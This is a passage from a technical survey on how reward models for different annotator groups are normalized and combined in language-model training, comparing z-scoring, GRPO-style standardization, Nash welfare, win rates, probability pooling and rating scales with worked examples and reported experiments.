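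| Source of the deviations | A | B | Ratio | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference policy | 3.5 | 0.39 | 8.9 | c |
| Reference policy that produces c 90% of the time | 1.3 | 0.25 | 5.2 | b |
| Policy trained on the unnormalized sum, β = 1 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 2.8 | b |
| Many prompts pooled, with varying offsets | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | a |

In the third row, training has nearly eliminated d, and A's deviation has shrunk much more than B's. Measuring deviations after some training therefore gives A more influence than measuring them at the start.

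The last row concerns the choice between one deviation per prompt and one per group. As with ranges, a single deviation per group preserves the difference between a group's strong and weak concerns, but pooling the rewards from all prompts mixes in the arbitrary offsets. The variance of the pooled rewards is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' means. Suppose every prompt has the rewards of the example, plus an offset that varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 for each group. The offsets then account for nearly all of B's pooled deviation but less than half of A's pooled variance, and a wins. To prevent this, a developer can subtract each group's mean on each prompt first and use

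s_k² = E_x[Var_y r_k(x, y)].

### Equal variance as equal say

People often standardize scores for convenience. D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci found that nobody seemed to have studied the general problem from a normative viewpoint. They derive the general form of a standardization function from a few weak assumptions.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) makes a moral argument for scaling utilities to equal variance. It covers comparisons between people and the formally similar problem of comparing how much is at stake according to different moral theories when someone is unsure which is right. It argues against the statistical methods that others had proposed, and claims that equalizing variance most plausibly gives every person or theory "equal say".

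For a policy trained with a KL penalty, equal say can have an exact meaning. Suppose training uses only group k's rewards, with a small weight w. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref · exp(w r_k/β). To a first approximation, the group's expected reward rises by

(w/β) · Var(r_k),

and the policy's divergence from the reference policy is w² Var(r_k)/(2β²), with both variances taken under the reference policy. If every group's variance is 1, equal small weights give each group the same gain in its own units and move the model equally far. Equal ranges don't guarantee this. A group that likes nearly all responses equally, with one rare favourite and one rare disaster, has a small variance for its range and would move the model very little.

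The equality holds only near the reference policy. With a weight of 1 and β = 1, training on A's z-scores alone raises A's average by 0.64 standard deviations, while training on B's alone raises B's by 0.98. A gains less because most of its spread comes from d, and its average can rise little further once the policy has stopped producing d, whereas B's spread comes mainly from a response that B scores highly.

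Equal variance also conflicts with some plausible axioms. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests ways of normalizing utility functions against several conditions. One is cloning indifference, the idea that duplicating an option should make no difference. Equal variance violates this condition on a plain list of responses. If the list contains six copies of c, B's favourite response, instead of one, the ratio of deviations falls from 8.9 to 5.9, and c loses to b, which now has the largest sum. The axiom that Dhillon and Mertens use to derive equal ranges excludes equal variance for the same reason, since a copy is a redundant option.

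Developers can avoid the problem with copies by weighting responses by their probability under the reference policy. Splitting c into six paraphrases with the same total probability then changes nothing. But this makes each group's influence depend on which responses the reference model tends to generate.

The objection about stakes applies as much to equal variances as to equal ranges. Like equalizing ranges, z-scoring also depends on responses that nobody would choose. Without d, the ratio is 4.2 and b has the highest sum.

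### Standardizing before or after adding

Many developers already standardize rewards during training, because popular algorithms do it at every step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several responses to a prompt and computes an advantage for each:

advantage of response i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the algorithm's name, "group" means the set of responses sampled for one prompt, not a group of people.

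When there are several rewards, the simplest approach is to add them and standardize the total. *GDPO (2026)*, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, instead standardizes each reward over the sampled responses before adding them. It then standardizes the sums over the whole training batch so that using more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

The change is meant to prevent a loss of information that the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training (2024)* calls reward collapse. Suppose a prompt has two sampled responses, and two groups, A and B, each give every response either 0 or 1. If both groups prefer the first response, the totals are 2 and 0. If A prefers the first response and B gives both responses 0, the totals are 1 and 0. Standardizing the totals gives advantages of 1 and −1 in both cases. Standardizing each group's rewards before summing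 them gives 2 and −2 in the first case, and 1 and −1 in the second.

With only two responses, standardizing each group's rewards separately preserves which response the group prefers but not how strongly. If group A prefers the first response by 3 and group B prefers the second by 0.01, their standardized rewards cancel when summed. Larger samples preserve some information about the relative sizes of gaps within each group, but none about how one group's gaps compare in size with another's.

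In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) separately standardized a reward for correct answers and a reward for speed to train a language model that can write several words at once. They found fewer near-ties between advantages than when standardizing the total reward, and faster and smoother training. The model's developers can decide how much speed a correct answer is worth, but the right balance between annotator groups is disputed.

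Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove that separate standardization changes the declared weights. For weights w_k that add up to 1,

Σ_k w_k (r_k − μ_k)/s_k = C Σ_k v_k (r_k − μ_k), where v_k = (w_k/s_k) / Σ_j (w_j/s_j)

and C is a positive number that is the same for every response. Training on separately standardized rewards is therefore training on the original rewards with weights v_k. These equal the declared weights only if all groups with positive weight have the same deviation. Otherwise, each weight can change by up to a factor of the largest deviation divided by the smallest. Adding first and standardizing afterwards keeps the declared weights in force.

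The deviations s_k come from the current policy's responses, so the weights v_k change during training. In the example with equal declared weights, A starts with 10% of the weight and B with 90%. Under the policy in the third row of the deviation table, A would have 26%.

Rownak and colleagues recommend adding the costs before standardizing. They study the control of a heavy-duty hybrid powertrain, with six costs such as fuel use and battery ageing. They divide each cost by a fixed reference value before adding, so the declared weights refer to a common scale. They acknowledge that standardizing before adding preserves each cost's standardized influence. The argument for adding first is weaker for annotator groups, whose rewards have no common scale to preserve. When the units are unknown, a declared weight of one half is no more faithful to an equal balance between the groups than a weight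 that changes with the standard deviations.

### Why a standardized average can't identify the worst-off group

Standardizing over the current policy's responses has a more basic flaw for max-min training, because every group's mean z-score over those responses is zero whatever the policy does. Even if the policy produces almost nothing but A's favourite, B's mean z-score is still zero. Every group would therefore be tied at every step when the algorithm looks for the one with the lowest mean. Max-min training on z-scores, such as the runs that Wang and colleagues compared with MPO, needs a mean from another source, such as the reference policy.

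Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, avoid the tie by taking a minimum for each response separately. They train language models to modify drug molecules so that several properties improve or stay within limits. After standardizing each property's reward over the sampled molecules, they combine the z-scores by

−log Σ_k exp(−z_k),

a smooth approximation to the minimum. Applied to the example's z-scores, this gives −0.24 for b and −0.32 for c, so b wins narrowly. In one test, the share of molecules that met the targets was 9.5% with a plain average of the z-scores and 37.3% with the smooth minimum. The model had reached 33.7% before this training. Molecules must satisfy all their requirements at once, which favours a minimum from the outset, so the result says little about compromises between people.

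The formula also differs from the max-min objective because it compares each response with what the current policy already gives each group. If training neglects B for a while, B's mean falls. Responses that used to be below average for B then count as average, and B gets no priority for its earlier loss.

### Preference groups with different pass rates

Standardization can also change the balance between groups when each prompt comes from a member of one group and only that person's preference counts. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. The model sees information about the user along with the prompt, and the reward measures how well the response suits that user.

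Suppose a response either passes, with a reward of 1, or fails, with a reward of 0, and a group's pass rate is ρ. The standard deviation is √(ρ(1−ρ)). GRPO then gives a passing response an advantage of √((1−ρ)/ρ) and a failing one −√(ρ/(1−ρ)). The average size of the advantage is

ρ · √((1−ρ)/ρ) + (1−ρ) · √(ρ/(1−ρ)) = 2√(ρ(1−ρ)).

This is 1 for a pass rate of 50%, and 0.6 for a pass rate of 10% or 90%. Groups that are moderately easy to satisfy therefore influence the model more than groups that are very easy or very hard, even if every group supplies the same number of prompts.

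The remedy, Personalized GRPO, instead standardizes each preference group's rewards with a running mean and standard deviation of all that group's rewards since training began. But this changes nothing in the pass-or-fail case above. If all of a group's prompts have the pass rate ρ, the running mean is ρ and the running standard deviation is √(ρ(1−ρ)), as before, so the pull is still 0.6 at a pass rate of 10% or 90%.

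The remedy makes a difference when a group's prompts vary. The new advantage equals

(s_sample/s_group) · (old advantage) + (μ_sample − μ_group)/s_group.

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so on average it doesn't favour any of them. The first term gives more weight to prompts on which the responses differ more in quality, just as a single range or deviation per group does. The rewards in these experiments came from correct answers or similarity to reference texts. With Bradley–Terry rewards, the running deviation would also include the arbitrary offsets between prompts.

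Wang, Peters and colleagues ran one experiment on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from about 6,000 people. They sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to predict which of four films a user would watch next. Their comparison includes the hidden-variable method of Poddar and colleagues.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
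|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Standardizing per cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Hidden variable per user | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Only Personalized GRPO was significantly more accurate than GRPO at the 5% level. Elsewhere, Wang, Peters and colleagues report accuracies of 65.8% and 63.8% for the two methods on what appears to be the same test, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

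The evidence that it treats groups more equally is weak. With a single cluster, which uses one running mean and deviation for everyone, accuracy was 73.0%, and the gap was 10.1 points, which is smaller than with ten clusters. The gap fell to 6.9 points with 20 clusters and rose to 26.9 with 50, perhaps because some clusters had too little data. Assigning users to ten clusters at random should work much like having one cluster, but it gave a gap of 18.4 points, so differences of a few points between methods could easily be chance.

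On three text-writing tasks, Personalized GRPO's gains over GRPO were mostly small. Two language models acting as judges chose its answers 50% to 56% of the time for music descriptions and 67% to 75% for book reviews.

### Freezing the statistics at the start

A developer who wants the unit to stay fixed during training can measure it once. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, do this for a model that answers medical questions. Their rewards measure correctness, usefulness, formatting and other qualities, some by pass-or-fail rules and some by learned reward models. Before reinforcement learning starts, they generate many answers with the fine-tuned model and record each reward's mean and standard deviation. They use these values throughout training and limit every z-score to a fixed interval, for instance from −5 to 5. They keep the statistics fixed because the policy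 changes quickly at first, and updating the statistics to match would keep changing the objective.

In the example, freezing the standard deviations changes the outcome. The table compares two versions of z-scoring at β = 1. One freezes the standard deviations at their values under the uniform reference policy, and the other updates them with the policy until both stop changing. The calculation omits GDPO's final rescaling over the batch.

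| Deviations | A | B | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 3.5 | 0.39 | 13% | 34% | 52% | 1% |
| Updated | 1.6 | 0.36 | 23% | 48% | 29% | 0.1% |

With frozen deviations, A's dislike of d still determines A's unit after the policy has almost stopped producing d. Updating the deviations corrects some of this imbalance by letting A regain influence over the choice among a, b and c, but a developer can't predict what weights the groups will end up with. Freezing them makes the objective explicit, and anyone can check it before training.

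Frozen statistics don't remove the need to choose weights. Xu and colleagues first tried adjusting the weights continually so that every reward contributed equally to the total. The rewards oscillated, and performance on some rarely triggered skills collapsed. They explain that formatting improved quickly, so the rule cut its weight and raised the weights of harder goals, which mostly amplified noise. Another likely cause is that the rule divides each contribution by the average total reward, which is close to zero at the start because z-scores average zero then.

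They then replaced the rule with weights that depend on difficulty, risk and overlap between rewards. On 100 hard questions, physicians found 9 severe errors with the new weights and 21 with the old rule. Both versions used frozen statistics, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of freezing them.

### When standardization enlarges noise

Z-scoring, like any rule that equalizes scales, enlarges chance differences in the rewards of an indifferent group.

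Z-scores can let a group with no preference decide the result. Suppose a third group, C, is indifferent between the four responses, but its reward model happens to return 0.05 for a, 0.02 for b, −0.04 for c and −0.03 for d. By the Bradley–Terry formula, even the largest gap implies only a 52% chance of picking a over c. Without normalization, C would change any response's total by at most 0.05. But the standard deviation is 0.037, so the z-scores are 1.36, 0.54, −1.09 and −0.82, and b now has the largest sum instead of c. If the errors had the opposite signs, the response chosen by the minimum would switch from b to c, because C would appear to be the worst-off group under b.

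The problem can get worse during training if the statistics are recomputed from the current policy's responses. When those responses become more alike, the real differences in reward between them shrink, but the reward model's errors may not shrink as fast.

Adding first doesn't prevent this. *Qwen-Planner-Agent (2026)*, a report from Alibaba on a system that carries out tasks on a phone, describes what happens when the reward is 1 for success minus a small penalty λ times the cost e of the steps taken. If every sampled attempt succeeds, only the penalty differs between them, and the standardized advantage is

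−λ(e_i − mean of e) / (λ s_e) = −(e_i − mean of e) / s_e.

The coefficient λ cancels, so a penalty meant to be minor has as much influence as success had on other tasks. The same would happen to a group with a declared weight of 0.01 on any prompt where the other groups' rewards are equal for all sampled responses. That may be harmless if the group has a real preference, but a serious problem if its rewards are noise.

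One remedy is to divide by the standard deviation or a fixed floor f, whichever is larger. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* sets f to the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward at a high success rate, such as 0.4 at 80%. It applies the floor to the standard deviation of the total reward, and rejects standardizing the rewards separately because that changes their effective weights. Rownak and colleagues also use a floor.

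For annotator groups, a floor of 0.2 would be enough to restore c as the winner of the three-group sum, and it would leave the z-scores of A and B unchanged. But the floor is in units of the original rewards, so choosing 0.2 means deciding that a deviation of that size is small for every group. This brings back part of the comparison that z-scoring was supposed to avoid. With only A and B, c wins if the floor is below 0.58, as in the z-scored sum; b wins if it is between 0.58 and 1.75; and a wins if it is higher, as in the unnormalized sum. A floor can also remove the influence of a group whose rewards are close together because its members disagree strongly with one another.

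Developers could instead exclude cases where the standard deviation is too small to trust. Hu and colleagues discard prompts for which the sampled responses differ too little in speed. With several groups, discarding a prompt because one group is indifferent would also discard the other groups' preferences, so it would be better to set only the indifferent group's z-scores to zero. A related problem arises at the start of training, when a running standard deviation is based on few rewards. Personalized GRPO uses the batch's own statistics until enough rewards have accumulated.

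Shrinkage uses an estimate of the error instead of a fixed cutoff. A developer can fit a group's reward model several times on resampled comparisons and measure how much each reward varies between fits. The group's reliability is the share of the variance in its fitted rewards that isn't error. Multiplying each group's z-scores by its reliability reduces the influence of unreliable groups. If the error in each reward has a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimated reliability is 0 for C, 98% for B and almost 100% for A, so C's z-scores become 0 and those of the other two hardly change. The multiplication has to come after z-scoring, because shrinking all of a group's rewards toward their mean by the same factor beforehand also shrinks their standard deviation by that factor, which leaves the z-scores unchanged.

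Shrinkage reduces the influence of small minorities. Suppose half the variance in such a group's fitted rewards is error. After z-scoring, its true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 1 for a group without error, and multiplying by the reliability lowers this to 0.35. Dividing the fitted rewards by the estimated standard deviation of the true rewards instead would give both the true rewards and the errors a standard deviation of 1. Unless the minority's annotators can supply more comparisons, the developer has to choose between giving the minority less influence and letting more noise into the objective.

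## Rules and data that need less normalization

Range normalization and z-scoring fix a zero and a unit for every group, but some rules need only one of these. The sum needs no common zero, and Nash welfare, the product of the groups' gains over a chosen zero, needs no common unit. Other rules replace rewards with probabilities or rankings, and some data contain more than pairwise choices.

### Nash welfare needs a zero but no unit

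Multiplying B's rewards by 4 multiplies B's gain from every response by 4. Every product is then also 4 times as large, so the ranking of the responses stays the same. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) mention in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that developers therefore don't have to tune the relative scales of the rewards.

The choice of zero still affects which response wins. If the zero is each group's worst response, the products are 5 × 1 = 5 for c, 8 × 0.5 = 4 for b and 0 for the others, so c wins. If the zero is the average under the reference policy, b wins because it is the only response that gives both groups a gain (2.5 for A and 0.1 for B). Developers have to exclude responses that put any group below its zero before they multiply. Otherwise d would beat b, with a product of −5.5 × −0.3 = 1.65 against 0.25, because both groups lose and the minus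 signs cancel. Developers also can't set the zero at each group's best response, because no group could then have a gain.

Social choice theorists call the property that distinguishes Nash welfare independence of individual scales. The corresponding property of the sum is independence of individual zeros. Both appear as special cases in two families of rules, which Zhong and colleagues and Park and colleagues use for M groups:

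((1/M) Σ_k v_k^α)^(1/α) and (1/α) log((1/M) Σ_k exp(α r_k)).

In the first family, v_k is group k's positive gain. The formula gives the average at α = 1, approaches Nash welfare as α goes to 0, and approaches the minimum as α goes to −∞. Multiplying all gains by the same number never changes the ranking, but only Nash welfare keeps the same ranking when each group's gains are multiplied by a different number. The second family is a version of the Kolm–Pollak rules. Adding the same constant to all rewards never changes its ranking, but only the average, which is its limit as α goes to 0, keeps the same ranking when a different constant is added for each group.

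Nash welfare still compares the groups, but it compares proportional changes in their gains, so doubling A's gain makes up for halving B's. Near any policy, the rule acts like a weighted sum in which group k's weight is 1/(R_k − z_k), where R_k is the group's expected reward and z_k is its zero. In the example with the reference average as zero and no KL penalty, the best mixture is 68% b and 32% c. A then gains 1.55 and B gains 0.26, so a unit of B's reward counts about six times as much as a unit of A's. Groups with smaller gains get larger weights, so the weights depend on where each zero is set. If a developer estimated B's reference average as 0.5 instead of 0.4, no single response would give both groups a gain.

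The constant C₀ that Zhong and colleagues add to keep all rewards positive weakens the independence from scale. With C₀ = 5 and d left out, the product is 45 for a and 44 for b, so a wins. Multiplying B's rewards by 4 before adding the constant changes the products to 45 for a and 56 for b, so b wins. The larger C₀ is relative to the rewards, the more closely the product agrees with the sum, so a large C₀ brings back the dependence on units that Nash welfare was supposed to remove.

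Developers who want the trained policy itself to be independent of scale can maximize

Σ_k log(R_k − z_k) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Multiplying one group's rewards by s adds log s to this objective for every policy, so the best policy stays the same even with the KL penalty. With the plain product and the same penalty, rescaling would change the best policy. If each group's zero is its average reward under the reference policy, every group's gain starts training at 0, where the logarithm is minus infinity. A developer could lower each zero slightly, but would have to choose the amount in that group's own units.

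Fan and colleagues also object to applying Nash welfare to average rewards. In their example, one policy picks one of two users at random, with equal probability, and gives that user a reward of 1 and the other 0. Another policy always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. Nash welfare computed from average rewards is slightly higher for the first policy, although one of the users gets nothing each time. Fan and colleagues prefer to compute welfare for each outcome and then average, which selects the second policy. For a language model with many prompts, this would require a meaningful zero for each prompt, as the prompt-by-prompt minimum does. It is also harder to compute, and they prove that for sequences of decisions, even finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best one is intractable in general.

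### Win rates in place of rewards

A group's win rate for a response is the probability that its annotators prefer it to a random response from the reference policy:

u_k(y) = Σ_y′ π_ref(y′) P_k(y preferred to y′).

Group k's win rate against the reference policy, u_k, lies between 0 and 1, so no group can gain unlimited influence through large rewards. Adding a constant to a group's rewards does not change its win rate, and the reference policy itself has a win rate of ½ for every group. A developer can use u_k in place of the reward r_k in the summed or max-min objective.

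There are two ways to count a response's wins within a group. One uses the rate at which the group's annotators choose that response over another, as given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The other counts a full win whenever the group as a whole prefers the response, however narrowly, and half a win for a tie.

| Response | Choice rate, A | Choice rate, B | Sum | Minimum | Full wins, A | Full wins, B | Sum | Minimum |
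|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.209 | 0.41 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| b | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.205 | 0.52 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| c | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.031 | 0.39 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| d | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.556 | 0.13 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

The minimum selects b either way. The sum of choice rates puts a just ahead of b, while the sum of full wins gives a tie between b and c.

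The choice rates still don't separate strength of preference from noise. If B's annotators had the same mild preferences but applied them with perfect consistency, their choice rates would equal the full wins. The sum would then be 1.31 for b and 0.93 for a, so b would win clearly. When people answer consistently, a win rate counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes that an annotator may be highly reliable on some types of prompts and much less so on others, so the same win rate can represent different stakes from prompt to prompt.

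Counting full wins removes this dependence on consistency by assuming that every win matters equally. With a uniform reference policy, this gives the Borda count with groups as the voters. Pooled reward models already follow the same rule with annotators as the voters, and Shirali and colleagues show that DPO does too. Like z-scores, Borda scores depend on responses that nobody would choose. For example, without d, a, b and c all get the same total.

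### Pooling probabilities

Park and colleagues propose asking labelers for a probability distribution over the candidate answers, showing how much they like each one. They then combine the distributions by

P(y) ∝ (Σ_k P_k(y)^α)^(1/α).

At α = 1, this is the average. It approaches the geometric mean as α goes to 0 and the minimum as α goes to −∞, with both rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

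In the example, one can compute each group's distribution from its rewards with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to a choice among several responses. Group k chooses response y with probability proportional to exp(r_k(y)).

| Pooling rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 1) | 44% | 26% | 22% | 9% |
| Geometric mean (α = 0) | 50% | 39% | 11% | 1% |
| Minimum (α = −∞) | 37% | 60% | 3% | <1% |

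Each group has a total probability of 1 to distribute, so offsets can't affect the result. But this total also sets a zero. Taking the logarithm of group k's probability gives

log P_k(y) = r_k(y) − log Σ_y′ exp(r_k(y′)),

which is MPO's normalized reward for a uniform reference policy at β = 1, apart from a constant that is the same for both groups. Pooling by the minimum therefore treats a response as equally good for two groups if both give it the same probability. The scale stays open. Multiplying B's rewards by 4 raises the share of b under the minimum from 60% to 80%.

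Except at α = 0, probability pooling is equivalent to combining rewards with Park and colleagues' logarithmic formula only if the sum of exp(r_k(y)) over responses is the same for every group. Park and colleagues state that the two are equivalent if choices follow the Plackett–Luce model and all labelers' rewards have a common lower bound, but a common lower bound fixes the zeros much less tightly than equal sums do. For example, if the lowest reward of both A and B is 0, the minimum of the rewards makes c the most likely response, at 43%, while the minimum of the probabilities still makes b the most likely.

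Asking people for probabilities directly avoids the choice model, but two people may mean different things by 0.6. People can also misreport. In an example by Park and colleagues with two answers and the minimum rule, one labeler's honest distribution is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). The pooled result is (0.33, 0.67). If the lone labeler instead reports (0.87, 0.13), the result becomes (0.6, 0.4), the distribution that labeler wanted.

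### Von Neumann winners

Zhong and colleagues also study groups whose choices may not fit any reward function, for instance because a group prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. They define a margin for every pair of responses,

N_k(y, y′) = 2P_k(y preferred to y′) − 1,

and average it over the groups with equal weights. A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over responses that has an average margin of at least 0 against every alternative. Such a distribution always exists, even when no single response qualifies. Suppose three groups rank three responses as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If each group has one vote per comparison, every response loses to another by two votes to one, but choosing each with probability ⅓ loses to nothing.

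The method compares margins but not reward levels. With the choice rates of the running example, a wins, because it is chosen in an average of 55% of comparisons with b, 63% with c and 74% with d. The unnormalized sum also picks a. For two groups whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average choice rate exceeds ½ exactly when the sum of the two reward gaps is positive, since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Zhong and colleagues point out this agreement with the utilitarian rule. So with two groups, choice noise again sets the unit of reward, and multiplying B's rewards by 4 makes b the winner.

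With three groups, the two rules can disagree, as pooling and summing did for the hundred annotators. If two groups each prefer y₁ by a reward gap of 2 and the third prefers y₂ by a gap of 5, the sum selects y₂, but averaging the groups' choice rates selects y₁, which has an average rate of 59%.

If each group gets one vote per comparison, the rule no longer even has to compare margins. In the running example, though, A and B then tie on every pair among a, b and c, and any mixture of these three is a von Neumann winner. A rule that ignores the strength of preferences cannot break a tie between two opposed groups.

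### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) avoids choosing a zero and a unit for each group's reward by using only the order in which the group ranks whole policies. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves that order unchanged. An ordinary voting rule would count the policies ranked below a given one, but there are infinitely many policies, so the method measures the volume they occupy.

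For one prompt with four responses, the possible policies form a tetrahedron with one response at each corner. Group A prefers response b to 97% of these policies by volume, and group B prefers it to 72%. For c, the figures are 35% and 100%. Response a is A's best and B's worst, so its figures are 100% and 0%. So b has both the largest sum and the largest minimum of these percentages. If the policy can mix responses, each group prefers a mix of 76% b and 24% c to 88% of all policies.

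This rule assumes that two groups are equally well off when their policies have the same percentile. It replaces the comparison of rewards with an assumption about which policies to count and how much weight each gets. Splitting c into several paraphrases would add dimensions and change the percentiles, even though the available content would be the same. The problem is worse for a language model because nearly all possible texts are useless. Any sensible policy would probably rank near the top for every group, and the groups' disagreements would shrink to tiny differences in percentile. *Policy Aggregation* approximates the volumes with a randomized method that is efficient for small decision problems but not for a space with one dimension per possible text.

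### What choices between gambles add

Annotators could also choose between options that involve chance, such as getting response b for certain or a lottery over a and c. Suppose A's annotators are indifferent between b and a lottery that gives a with probability ¾ and c otherwise. If they maximize expected utility, b's utility is three quarters of the way from c's to a's, which matches A's rewards of 4 for a, 3 for b and 0 for c.

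Gambles are especially useful for large gaps, such as A's gap between c and d, which ordinary comparisons measure poorly. A's annotators should be indifferent between c and a lottery that gives a with probability 5/9 and d otherwise. Near that probability their choices split almost evenly, so a modest number of choices is enough to locate it. The indifference point also doesn't depend on how noisy the annotators are, as long as the noise favours neither option.

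A person's choices between gambles fix the ratios of that person's reward gaps. They don't show how A's gaps compare with B's, because none of A's gambles includes a gain or loss for B. Multiplying all of B's utilities by 4, or adding 5 to them, changes none of B's choices. A developer with this data would know more exactly where each response lies in each group's range, but would still have to decide how to weigh one group's range against the other's.

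### Ratings on a shared scale

Ratings might supply that comparison, because everyone answers with the same words or numbers. Suppose both groups rate the four responses from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. A's average ratings for a, b, c and d are 6.5, 6, 4.5 and 2, and B's are 3, 4, 5 and 3.2. Within each group, the gaps between ratings are proportional to the gaps between fitted rewards, but one rating point equals 2 units of A's reward and only half a unit of B's. If a rating point means the same to both groups, one unit of B's reward equals four of A's.

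The result depends on whether B's annotators use the scale as A's do.

| Assumption about B's ratings | Corrected ratings, B | Largest sum | Largest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same use of the scale as A | 3, 4, 5, 3.2 | b | c |
| One point too harsh | 4, 5, 6, 4.2 | b | b |
| Only half as far from 4 as they should be | 2, 4, 6, 2.4 | c | c |

Harshness changes the minimum's choice and timidity changes the sum's, just as an offset and a scale do in fitted rewards.

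People differ in how often they pick the ends of a scale regardless of the question. Survey researchers have long studied this tendency, called extreme response style, and Eric Greenleaf published a way of measuring it in 1992. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) examines the related problem of how safety raters from different backgrounds respond to differences in severity.

The simplest correction is to z-score each rater's ratings by subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes harshness and timidity, but also any real differences in how satisfied people are or how much they care. A regression with a separate intercept for each rater has the same problem, since a low intercept may mean that the rater is harsh or that the responses served them badly.

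In surveys with anchoring vignettes, everyone also rates the same short descriptions of hypothetical people, and researchers attribute differences in those ratings to differences in how people use the scale. Gary King and colleagues popularized the method in 2004 with a survey in which Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did. Correcting for scale use reversed the order. The method assumes that people understand the described situations in the same way, and that each person rates them by the same standard they apply to their own situation.

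For language models, rating a common set of responses wouldn't serve this purpose, because the groups may truly value those responses differently. A vignette would have to describe how an answer affected someone, such as a patient who followed wrong advice and spent a week in hospital. Even then, A and B could disagree about how bad that is.

Some datasets already contain ratings. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links ratings on a sliding scale from 1 to 100 to about 1,500 anonymous participants, along with their backgrounds and stated preferences. Researchers can follow how one person uses the scale across conversations. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides both absolute ratings and pairwise choices for alternative responses to open-ended questions, with 25 judgments of each pair and ten pairs for each of 50 prompts. Researchers who have both kinds of data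 can check how many rating points correspond to a Bradley–Terry gap of 1, and whether that number differs between groups. If it does, choice noise and rating points can't both be common units, but the difference wouldn't show which of them, if either, is.

Viano and colleagues train a policy on ratings together with choices. Their loss penalizes the difference between the policy's implied reward gap and the gap between the two ratings. Using only gaps makes sense for a single reward function because it cancels a rater's harshness. For max-min training, however, it discards the information about levels that makes ratings attractive.

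### An early test of three welfare rules

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) combined predictions for individual people in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, which predates most work on group reward models. They asked small groups in the United Kingdom to write opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, then drafted 16 statements that the whole group might support. A reward model predicted each participant's agreement with each statement from the question and their written opinion. The system combined these predictions into a welfare score and selected the statement that scored highest.

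Bakker and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that preferences were cardinal and comparable between participants, so they could select statements by the average, product or minimum of the predicted preferences. In a separate experiment, participants rated the statements that each rule had selected, and the researchers calculated all three kinds of welfare from those ratings. If switching the rule worked, each rule's statement should have scored highest on the kind of welfare that the rule maximizes. For example, the statement selected by the minimum should have had the highest minimum rating.

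None of the rules showed the expected advantage. In the only comparison whose confidence interval excluded chance, statements selected by the average had a higher minimum rating than those selected by the minimum, the opposite of what was expected. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the rules largely made similar selections because selecting by the average had already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters. The differences may also have been too small to detect. Selecting among 16 drafts by the average beat taking a single draft only about 60% of the time, so two ways of selecting among the same drafts were unlikely to differ much.

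Offsets are another possible explanation. Bakker and colleagues converted participants' 1-to-7 ratings of every statement into pairwise preferences to train the reward model, and dropped pairs that differed by one point or less. Each pair came from one person answering one question, so a constant that depends on the question and the person's opinion cancels from the training loss, even though all participants share one reward model. If one participant's opinion lowered the scores of all drafts enough, the minimum would always be that participant's score, whether or not they disliked the drafts most. The average would still rank the drafts in the same order. This would fit the result that went the wrong way, but the published data don't show how large such offsets were. Researchers could test the explanation by training the reward model to predict the ratings themselves, which would keep their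 neutral point, and repeating the comparison.

The data also show how unreliable ratings can be. Participants rated each statement twice, and about a third of the participants were too inconsistent for Bakker and colleagues to use their ratings.

### Later comparisons without human ratings

No similar test on human ratings seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 parties and found that a policy trained for Nash welfare also came closer to the best achievable average and minimum than one trained on a pooled reward model. The parties' true rewards were known and used a common normalization, so the simulation doesn't test the effect of wrong zeros or units.

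*GT-HarmBench* (2026) evaluates language models in scenarios based on six two-player games. The sum, the minimum and Nash welfare, with payoffs measured from each player's lowest, identify the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios. All the exceptions are versions of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. In these scenarios, the sum often ranks mutual cooperation equal to an outcome in which one player concedes, while the minimum and Nash welfare select only mutual cooperation.

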